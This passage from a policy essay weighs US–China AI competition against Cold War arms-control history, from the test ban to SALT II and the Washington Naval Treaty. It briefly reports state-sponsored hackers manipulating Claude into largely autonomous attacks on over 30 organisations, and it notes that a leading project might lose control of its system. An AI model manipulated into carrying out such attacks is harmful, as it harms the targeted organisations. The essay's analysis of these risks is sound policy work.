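Mythos Preview also shows how a lead can frighten a rival. Ferguson writes that the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that protects important networks. It also linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. It gave access through Project Glasswing to more than 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

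Anthropic describes this as defensive work, and it may be. But Mythos could serve an attacker just as well, and China has no access to it. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, Washington cut off all foreign access in June. The article also summarises an August Bloomberg report that officials in Beijing privately saw the model as a potential offensive weapon. Martin reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, or mention China's own hacking.

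Chinese officials want American technology and have some reason to exaggerate their alarm, but they seem to have said much the same in private as in public. The distrust also extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. He keeps working because other companies would go ahead without him, and feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He particularly does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is thinking more about companies and his career than about war, but he reasons as states do in a security dilemma.

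The argument must also show that fear would lead China to act first, and Ferguson makes the boldest case that it would. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and thinks President Xi could reasonably suspect that Washington will strike before China completes its military build-up. Xi might therefore try to gain control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Borrowing an idea from the China scholar Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggests that Beijing could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. He thinks most experts underestimate how close such a crisis is. They expect Xi to wait for the Taiwanese election of January 2028, but waiting would prolong the risk of an American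 cyberattack.

Ferguson infers this from China's position and offers no direct evidence that Beijing is planning it. He cites an article in which Chen called for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets, but those are defensive measures. Bloomberg's sources described much milder plans. Officials were drafting sanctions and restrictions on American AI companies in case Washington moved first, and The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that they had no immediate plans to act against those companies. They also wanted a friendly atmosphere for Xi's visit to the United States in September.

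Moving on Taiwan would also be a poor response to the threat. Mythos already runs on chips in American data centres, so taking TSMC would not disable it. Losing new chips would badly slow American AI over the following years, which might appeal to a government worried about the next decade. But Ferguson argues that China feels endangered now, during an American lead that may last only six months. A crisis over Taiwan might also provoke the American cyberattack that he thinks Xi fears.

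Ferguson's historical comparison also partly weakens his argument. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb, not by going to war. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, a pressure tactic closer to Freymann's customs scheme than to an invasion. Ferguson would say that Stalin could rely on Truman's restraint, while Xi has no such assurance from Trump.

So Ferguson supports the claim that China has reason to be afraid much better than the claim that fear will make it attack. Patell and Guest note that other writers disagree sharply about the odds of a preventive war over AI. They also mention that a frightened country might develop and use AI more recklessly to keep up. This seems more likely than a crisis over Taiwan, and it is enough to support the tragic realist's argument. The argument doesn't depend on a war between nuclear powers, though even a small chance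 of one would strengthen it.

### Can the United States reassure China by itself?

If fear is the problem, the leading country might promise not to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest, of the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine this option in detail. By "restraint" they mean a unilateral commitment by the United States not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if powerful AI would make this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". The commitment would limit how the United States uses its AI systems but would not stop it from building them.

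They see two main obstacles to making the promise believable. Penalties that matter to the United States today might matter little once it dominated the world. Its intentions might also change, either because new people took office or because the same people found power tempting.

A simple model shows why some promises fail. Suppose an aggressive state would gain *V* by exploiting its advantage.

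- If it has made a pledge that would cost it *m* to break, exploiting is worth *V* − *m* and keeping its word is worth 0. It keeps its word only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.
- If it has instead spent *m* in advance to prove its good faith, exploiting is worth *V* − *m* and holding back is worth −*m*. The money is gone either way, so exploiting is still better by *V*.

Gestures that require large sacrifices therefore reveal very little. An aggressive state would gladly make those sacrifices, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready. Penalties for breaking the promise can work, but world domination might be worth so much that no ordinary penalty would be a sufficient deterrent. Patell and Guest consider a range of measures with these difficulties in mind.

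| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and diplomacy | Breaking a pledge would damage the country's reputation | Voters might not mind, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern how models behave | Models would refuse to help trample other countries | Developers cannot yet make models obey reliably, and rivals could not easily check |
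| A stronger role for Congress in first strikes and covert action | A president would find it harder to act alone | A quick attack by machines might escape the legal definitions |
| Keeping American chips in another country | That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word | The right amount is hard to set, and the United States might take the chips back by force |
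| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The United States could not use them to strike first | Rivals would need to know that it had no others, and either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic damage to key American assets after a first strike | Aggression would punish itself | A false alarm could be disastrous |

The first three measures are possible now but weak. The others might be more convincing, but they depend on technology that does not exist or on concessions that the United States is very unlikely to make. Patell and Guest hope that several measures together would achieve what none could alone. If China were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, they think complete reassurance would probably be impossible. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which China is unsure on both points. The United States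 would then only have to make an attack seem not worth the risk until the balance of power changed.

They also answer the complaint that reassuring an adversary is a concession. The United States would be doing it for its own safety, much as it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces in the Cold War to keep the peace rather than prepare for victory. This answer is good for the less demanding measures, but less persuasive for a device that would cripple American data centres without human approval.

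For a tragic realist, the larger problem is that a promise about use addresses only the rival's fear. An American project could keep the promise and still lose control of its own system. Patell and Guest leave agreements between several countries to future research, although they suspect that these could include stronger measures. There is good reason to think so, because their hardest problem is that a dominant state no longer has to care about penalties. If the US and China both limited what they built, neither would become that dominant, and each could still punish the other for cheating.

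### Premise 5: Prudence favours mutual limits, with deterrence retained

The tragic realist therefore wants both governments to observe limits on frontier AI while keeping their nuclear forces and cyber defences. The two countries would go on competing, and each could still deter an attack. These limits fall short of disarmament, which Morgenthau thought rivals could achieve only after they stopped fearing each other.

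Ferguson calls for a new détente along these lines. He wants an arms control agreement that covers AI, and he wants Washington and Beijing to use their joint dominance to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading to other countries, much as the nuclear powers have tried to stop the spread of the bomb. The leading companies would also have to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public. He also gives a reason for American self-restraint that does not depend on China. The United States has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and he doubts that it can afford an uncontrolled arms race with anyone.

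Ferguson's proposal would make the world safer from terrorists and criminals, but it might do little about the race. The two governments could keep dangerous models from everyone else while each built stronger ones in secret. The proposal would also burden China more, because Chinese companies depend more on open-weight models and Beijing presents open AI as its gift to poorer countries. Ferguson thinks China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union waited until it had caught up, and it is uncertain whether China would sign before reaching rough parity.

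Any such agreement might reward the less scrupulous side. CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated Anthropic's Claude into attacking more than 30 organisations, with AI agents doing up to 90% of the work on their own. Beijing routinely denies such operations, so an American official might reasonably doubt that it would be honest about its training runs.

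This objection is close to decisive against unilateral restraint. Mutual restraint is easier to defend, because a country can resume development when it catches its rival cheating. Racing also rewards unscrupulous developers, since those that skip safety tests will release their models sooner. And the hackers in this case were using an American model, so they had a better weapon because of the American lead. But if a rival could cheat without being caught, and a few months of cheating could decide the contest, a prudent government should refuse to sign an agreement. The argument for mutual limits depends on some confidence that at least one of those conditions is false.

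Critics may also say that prudence is too vague to guide policy, since almost any policy can be called prudent. Kissinger and Allison's essay is open to this complaint because it recommends talks without naming any limit on AI development that the talks should produce. But prudence becomes more useful if leaders ask, for each policy, what would happen if its main assumption were wrong and whether their country could recover.

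A race for dominance relies on the winner being able to control what it builds. If it can't, there may be no recovery. A unilateral halt relies on China following or on a Chinese lead being tolerable, and the United States might not recover from being wrong about that either. Mutual limits rely on each side being able to detect serious cheating in time. If a country failed to detect it but had kept its chips and engineers, it could start racing again, some months behind. That would be bad, but the country could survive it under most plausible assumptions about how much a few months' lead is worth.

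Two careful officials could apply the test and still disagree about how strict the limits should be. The alternative goal of "winning the AI race" is no more precise, because it does not specify how large a lead would be enough, what the leader should do with it, or when it would be safe to stop.

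## How the United States and the Soviet Union limited arms during détente

The United States and the Soviet Union once did much of what the tragic realist argument recommends. Between 1963 and 1972 they agreed to restrict nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, missile defences and missile launchers, while each kept enough weapons to destroy the other. The later agreements were made during *détente*, the relaxation of tension that lasted from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. They are good evidence that bitter rivals can limit their arms. But the agreements also had important omissions, and the two countries' combined stock of long-range nuclear warheads grew by 85% in the eight years after 1972.

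### From the Cuban missile crisis to the test ban

In October 1962 American spy-plane flights revealed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), this failure persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer worth pursuing. But both governments also learned from the crisis to value superior strength. Kennedy told the West German chancellor that November that the United States had got its way because it had stronger forces. The Soviet Union began rapidly building more long-range missiles, which *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, attributes to the Soviet retreat over Cuba.

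Soviet and Western negotiators began discussing a ban on nuclear tests in 1955. Fallout had made testing unpopular around the world. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected 8, and its fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* describes how the talks then stalled for years over verification. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would allow at most three visits a year, but the United States insisted on at least seven.

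In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty, relying instead on loosely worded public statements. The pause lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, although neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing, and it began two days later. The United States resumed two weeks after that.

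Khrushchev broke the deadlock in July 1963 by proposing to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides thought their own instruments could detect a violation. He had rejected the same idea from the United States and Britain a year earlier. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. It required no inspectors. Its text, in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, allowed countries to test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders, and to withdraw on three months' notice.

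The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not limit the number or power of nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that it might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. The treaty was a larger obstacle to countries that did not yet have the bomb, because developing one without open-air tests would be much harder. Of these countries, West Germany worried Moscow most.

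### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, showed that even a poor country could build the bomb. McNamara estimated that several other countries might follow, including India, Japan, Sweden and Israel. American officials feared being drawn into regional nuclear wars and losing influence over states that could defend themselves, and Soviet leaders had similar fears.

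Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their civil nuclear plants to check that they do not divert material to weapons. The five countries that already had the bomb could keep it. They promised not to give it to others and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty did not oblige them to reach an agreement or give up any warheads.

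Each superpower made a concession to reach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States quietly abandoned a plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union stopped demanding a ban on NATO's existing arrangement for training allied troops to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. Several of the countries that mattered most, including India, Pakistan and Israel, refused to sign, and France and China stayed out for decades. The treaty is evidence that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, but weak evidence that they can restrain themselves, because it mainly restricted other countries.

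### Why the superpowers limited missile defences

The superpowers first agreed to limit their own strategic weapons, those built for a nuclear war between them, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. They agreed most easily about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Limiting a defensive weapon made sense because each side relied on its ability to retaliate, and a defence works best against a retaliation already weakened by a first strike.

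Suppose a country has 1,500 warheads, and an enemy with 500 interceptors destroys all but 300 of them in a surprise attack. The interceptors could never have stopped all 1,500, but they might stop most of the 300. The enemy's interceptors are therefore most useful if it strikes first. Knowing this, the country might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. If both sides remain without missile defences, neither can gain by attacking, and neither has to fire early. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes the paradox that this reasoning treats missiles aimed at cities as defensive and shields against them as a threat.

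A missile defence also gives the other side a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. Some American officials hoped that strict limits on interceptors would remove this incentive, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. In December 1970 Moscow proposed an agreement on missile defences alone, which would have left it free to keep modernising its offensive missiles, but Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

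American politics did as much as strategic theory to produce the treaty. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow, and President Nixon wanted a larger American system called Safeguard, with 12 sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American missile defences would eventually be far better than Soviet ones. But they saw that Congress would not pay for all 12 sites, so they supported a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to as few sites as the United States. When the Senate later seemed more willing to pay, they regretted supporting equal limits and asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, and Nixon accepted it.

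The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two governments later reduced this to one site each. According to a State Department letter to Nixon (1972), the treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and banned the deployment of systems based on technologies that nobody had yet built. The Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow. The United States could finish its site in North Dakota but had to abandon the one it had begun in Montana. Both could continue research and test interceptors at agreed ranges.

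### The 1972 ceilings

The two governments signed the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons on the same day. It was to last five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. Neither could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles, and they could add submarine launchers only by dismantling as many older ones. The figures below come from the State Department and from the text and commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

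| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines in May 1972, including those under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum launchers on submarines, if older launchers were dismantled | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| ABM interceptors at operational sites | 200 | 200 |

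The Soviet Union could therefore have about 2,358 offensive launchers and the United States 1,710. American negotiators accepted the difference because the United States had more than twice as many warheads, more accurate missiles and far more bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The freeze had little effect on the United States, which had no new launchers under construction, but it probably constrained the Soviet Union. An American briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), estimated that at its current rate of building the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years; the agreement allowed 62. The paper acknowledged that the Soviet Union might not have planned to build more land-based missiles anyway.

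Each side checked the other with satellites and other "national technical means", so neither had to let in inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with these methods or deliberately hide what they were meant to observe. Either government could raise suspicions in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. Morgenthau had thought it utopian to expect effective inspection. He was still right about visits to Soviet territory, but satellites could count missile silos, which are large and take a long time to build.

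The terms depended on what satellites could see. For example, the two sides agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10–15%, which limited the size of the missiles inside. But they did not limit the missiles' accuracy or the number of warheads each carried. The State Department said in its letter that the United States could go on converting its launchers for two new missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, each of which carried several warheads.

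### Multiple warheads and the race in quality

A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads, known as MIRVs, can attack several places at once, which changes how many missiles a first strike requires. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo.

- With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all 1,000 missiles to destroy about 500, leaving the victim with 500 and itself with none.
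- With three warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left.
- With ten warheads per missile, 200 missiles would be enough.

Multiple warheads therefore undermined land-based missiles in much the way the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent, by increasing both the advantage of striking first and the danger of waiting. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, calls multiple warheads far more destabilising than missile defences.

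The freeze on launchers did not slow the growth in warheads. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces these estimates from the Defense Department's annual reports:

| Date | US strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

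These are unclassified estimates, and the classified ones were probably higher, but the pattern is clear enough. The United States added 2,700 warheads during the five years of the Interim Agreement, and the Soviet Union then did most of its catching up in the late 1970s. This growth also counts against the hope that limiting defences would remove the pressure to add offensive weapons.

The negotiators left multiple warheads out, which the American briefing paper blamed on Soviet terms and the Soviet refusal of inspections. Verification was difficult, since a satellite cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile, and Nitze believed that technicians could swap them within six hours. But Nixon and Kissinger, then his national security adviser, had already rejected a complete ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads. These were an American strength, and giving them up would have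 left the Soviet Union with an advantage in larger missiles.

Nitze at first favoured a ban. At a meeting in November 1969 he already foresaw that the Soviet Union would eventually put more warheads on its bigger missiles. By the following March he had changed his mind, partly because the United States had come to rely on the technology. His biographer adds that Soviet interest in a ban seems to have made him more suspicious of it.

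By 1975 the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-18, a very large missile that could carry many warheads. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, feared that a couple of hundred such missiles might soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles. Many of his colleagues thought this unlikely. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had described a successful strike on the American missiles as "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and American submarines could have retaliated anyway. Even so, the Soviet build-up led to a huge American one in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as Podvig (2008) describes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*.

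This episode is the closest to tragedy in Lebow's sense. The United States used a technical advantage that some of its officials knew to be temporary, and within a decade it feared the same technology in Soviet hands. It is less clear that offering a ban would have prevented this, because the Soviet Union might have refused any ban it could not exploit.

### Three explanations of the limits

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of arms control, thought its purpose was *strategic stability*, a balance in which neither side has any reason to strike first. Cameron describes a 1985 article in which Schelling praised the 1972 agreements for securing this stability and complained that arms control had since "gone off the tracks". Schelling thought negotiators were arguing about numbers while ignoring accuracy, readiness and how many warheads were available for each target.

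Schelling's theory explains the design of the ABM Treaty well, but not why governments that supposedly wanted stability let missiles with multiple warheads spread. The problem dates back to the 1972 agreements he admired, in which both governments left multiple warheads unrestricted.

Cameron argues that arms control was only partly about strategic stability, and that the superpowers also used it to contain several threats to their joint dominance. One was Germany, and the test ban came with an unwritten bargain that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone and West Germany would stay non-nuclear. Another was the spread of nuclear weapons to newly independent states. By the late 1960s both governments also faced unrest. Americans were turning against the Vietnam War and the cost of the Cold War, while the Soviet Union sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop reforms there. Nixon badly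 needed a diplomatic success by the end of 1970, and an arms agreement was one of the few he could achieve.

Cameron can also explain why the United States kept improving its weapons. Once the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, West Europeans had reason to doubt that an American president would risk his own cities for theirs. Nixon doubted it too, and said privately that "No president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn." A technical lead helped to reassure the allies, even if it would have made little difference in a war. Without that reassurance, West Germany might have wanted its own bomb, which would have undone the earlier agreements. So the limits on the number of weapons depended partly on the competition to improve them.

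This is persuasive for the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it makes American policy look more coherent than it was. Cameron admits that the strategy is much clearer in hindsight. Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty shows officials who wanted incompatible things. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different theory of why wars happen:

- Supporters of *disarmament* blame arms industries and the militarism they encourage, so they want fewer weapons.
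- Supporters of *stability* blame weapons that reward a first strike, so they want to restrict those.
- Supporters of *advantage* blame aggressive states, so they want limits that keep such states weaker than their own.

Kissinger held two of these views at once. He told Nixon in a May 1969 memo that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to get rid of missile defences for good. Laird and Packard wanted to delay Soviet defences until Congress was ready to pay for better American ones. All three could support the same treaty because Smith got strict limits immediately, while Laird and Packard kept the right to do research and to withdraw. Supporters of disarmament embraced the treaty later, hoping it would make deep cuts in missiles possible.

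The withdrawal clause shows how much these hidden disagreements mattered. Smith's side and the Soviet delegation thought it unnecessary, but officials in the Pentagon and the White House insisted on it. President George W. Bush gave notice under it in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty the following June, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty had still lasted 30 years, though some of its American supporters had regarded it as temporary.

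Maurer gives the best account of the American side in 1972, because he uses documents to show what different officials wanted. Soviet motives are harder to establish because, as Maurer notes, few Soviet records are available. He thinks Moscow may also have been seeking a margin of superiority.

### Prudence or competition by other means?

Kissinger thought a government had to compete and negotiate at the same time. In his memoirs he presented détente as a way to avoid repeating two failures, Europe's drift in 1914 into a war nobody wanted and the democracies' appeasement of an aggressor in the 1930s. The Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris* quotes his description of the policy as "both containment and an effort to relax tensions". Under his policy of *linkage*, progress on things the Soviet Union wanted, such as trade and technology, depended on its help elsewhere, above all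 in Vietnam. He also resisted Soviet influence in the Middle East and southern Africa.

Kissinger had no illusions about Soviet aims and did not expect détente to become a friendship. A 1971 report to the Soviet leadership recommended avoiding direct confrontation in order to make Washington more willing to accept Soviet interests. During détente, the two countries continued to back opposite sides in wars in Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

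Kissinger negotiated anyway because he could not find a sensible way to use nuclear weapons. In 1974 he asked the Pentagon for a limited nuclear response to an imagined Soviet invasion of Iran. The generals first proposed firing about 200 nuclear weapons at bases near the border, which appalled him. They then proposed blocking two roads with two weapons and an atomic mine, but he thought the Soviet leaders would take this for weakness. Morgenthau had described the same problem ten years earlier.

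The arms limits were prudent by Morgenthau's standard because they rested on a shared fear of nuclear war, not on trust. They can also fairly be called competition by other means, since Laird wanted the ABM Treaty to protect a future American advantage and Moscow wanted the United States to recognise the Soviet Union as an equal. These descriptions are compatible because Morgenthau never claimed that prudence has to be unselfish.

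Lebow wants powerful states to restrain themselves in proportion to their power, and the United States did poorly by that standard. It was furthest ahead in multiple warheads, and it declined to limit them. It gave up most of its planned missile defences, in which Laird also expected it to lead, but only after half the Senate had voted against them. The freeze on launchers stopped the Soviet Union from building more at a time when the United States was not building any. Leaders accepted each limit because their rival, their legislature or their budget had already ruled out the alternative.

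The Soviet record is similar. Moscow showed little interest in serious talks about missiles until it was close to parity. According to ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev feared another great war and complained in 1974 that both countries were wasting billions on nuclear weapons. This probably made him more willing to negotiate, but the Soviet Union still more than doubled its warheads by 1980. Senior Soviet officers said after the Cold War that by the early 1970s their leaders had stopped believing they could win a nuclear war, and that the arsenal kept growing mainly because of inertia in the arms industry.

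A tragic realist can take some comfort that the 1972 limits did not depend on humble leaders, who are rare. The people who agreed to them were suspicious and wanted to win, yet both sides accepted a large and lasting restriction on missile defence. But it is hard to prove that the limits made war less likely. The Hoover essay points out that there were fewer armed conflicts involving states during Kissinger's years in office than just before or after. Too much else changed in those years for this to be strong evidence, and the superpowers might have avoided nuclear war without any agreement.

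### Opposition at home and the end of détente

Nixon wanted an agreement before the November 1972 election. Kissinger negotiated much of SALT in secret with the Soviet ambassador, often without informing the official American delegation. This was quick, but it left him with few allies when critics attacked the result. Nitze, who had spent more than two years on the talks, arrived at the signing ceremony in Moscow after the leaders had signed and left. He grudgingly defended the agreements in the Senate, but worried that Americans would think the arms race was over and stop paying for new weapons.

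Critics objected to the higher Soviet launcher numbers. In September 1972 the Senate approved the Interim Agreement with an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence. It required that any future treaty give the United States limits no lower than those of the Soviet Union. Because the two forces were so different, unequal ceilings had made the first agreement possible, and the amendment made another such bargain much harder.

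Jackson and other members of Congress also held up a trade deal to press Moscow to let more Jews emigrate. Emigration had been rising, but then it fell. Liberals accused Kissinger of ignoring human rights, especially in right-wing dictatorships, and conservatives accused him of appeasement. When Soviet-backed forces gained ground in Angola in 1975, Congress refused to fund the American response. Kissinger complained that he could now neither resist the Soviet Union nor reward it for moderation. Ronald Reagan, running for president in 1976, said that the United States had "become number two in military power" and promised to end détente.

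The next treaty took almost seven years. President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an outline at Vladivostok in 1974, but President Carter wanted lower limits, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as reproduced by the American Presidency Project, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. This time the limits were equal, as Jackson had demanded, and covered bombers.

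SALT II also finally limited multiple warheads. Each side could have no more than 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads, of which up to 820 could be land-based, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. No land-based missile could carry more than ten warheads, the most either side had flight-tested. Neither side could see inside the other's missiles, but each could watch the other's test flights, so using tests as the standard partly solved the problem of verification. This suggests that negotiators might have been able to limit multiple warheads a decade earlier, when there were far fewer of them, if both governments had wanted to.

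The Senate never voted on SALT II. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The invasion is usually taken as the end of détente. Even before it, the treaty faced determined opposition in the Senate, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had gained more from the earlier agreements.

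Both countries largely observed SALT II's limits even though the treaty was never ratified. Carter, and then Reagan, agreed to do so as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and Brezhnev made a similar promise, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan had campaigned against détente and was building up American forces, yet he kept to the treaty for more than five years before abandoning it in 1986. The informal halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 had lasted less than three years. One likely reason SALT II lasted longer is that it set detailed limits that each side could check for itself, so neither had to rely on the other's vague promises.

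## Other cases of great-power restraint and the conditions they suggest

The détente-era agreements were too similar to show which circumstances made them work. Five other attempts at restraint vary more. One failed outright, and a party to another hid an enormous violation for two decades.

### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

American officials began planning for the end of their atomic monopoly before they had a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research for the government, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, they thought only international agreements could protect the country from the bigger bombs that an arms race would produce. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for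 such control made between July 1944 and June 1946.

The most ambitious proposal for restraint was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, based mainly on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's ideas. It proposed an international authority that would own and run nearly everything needed to make an atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes that the report left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of Moscow. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added penalties. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

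Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and introducing checks afterwards. The American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet plan required it to give them up before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Neither government changed its position. The United States was bringing its troops home and saw the bomb as a way to counter the Soviet army in Europe. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. The American plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

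Baruch's attack on the veto made it easy for the Soviet Union to reject his plan, but better wording would probably not have saved it, since the Soviets were already working as fast as they could on a bomb. Truman restrained himself while only the United States had the bomb, but his restraint left no limits in place once that monopoly ended.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

The United States and Japan kept building large fleets after the First World War, and Britain had to try to match them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, invited the naval powers to Washington in 1921 and opened by proposing that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the relative size of their fleets. The table gives the resulting limits in tons, taken from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*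 (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

According to Somogyi and Blanton's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022), the main motive for the treaty was money. The American economy was in recession, and voters blamed arms races for the First World War. Britain still had the largest fleet, but it accepted equality with the United States because continued racing might have left it in third place.

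Japan had the hardest choice. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), its navy thought it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy's calculations were similar, so the Americans held out for 60%. Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister, overruled his officers and accepted 60%. In return he got Article XIX, which banned new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Without strong bases nearby, an American fleet would find it much harder to fight in Japanese waters, which partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet.

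The conference also dealt with the disputes behind the arms race. Britain ended an alliance with Japan that had worried the United States, and the powers promised not to seek new privileges in China.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships worked, but the competition moved to other types of ship. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built more cruisers. It also left them with nearly full quotas for battleships and nearly empty ones for carriers, which encouraged them to turn half-built hulls into carriers. Two Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

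Another treaty in 1930 limited cruisers, but by then Japanese officers who resented the ratio were challenging the whole arrangement. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The other powers protested but did nothing effective to punish Japan, according to EBSCO's *International Conference on Naval Limitation Begins*. The original treaty had lasted nearly fifteen years, which is respectable by Morgenthau's modest standard.

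### Biological weapons, 1969–1972

On 25 November 1969 the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons, pledging to destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, presented this as one of several "major initiatives in the disarmament field". The sacrifice was small, because wind and infection make such weapons hard to control and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Poorer countries might also have learned from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

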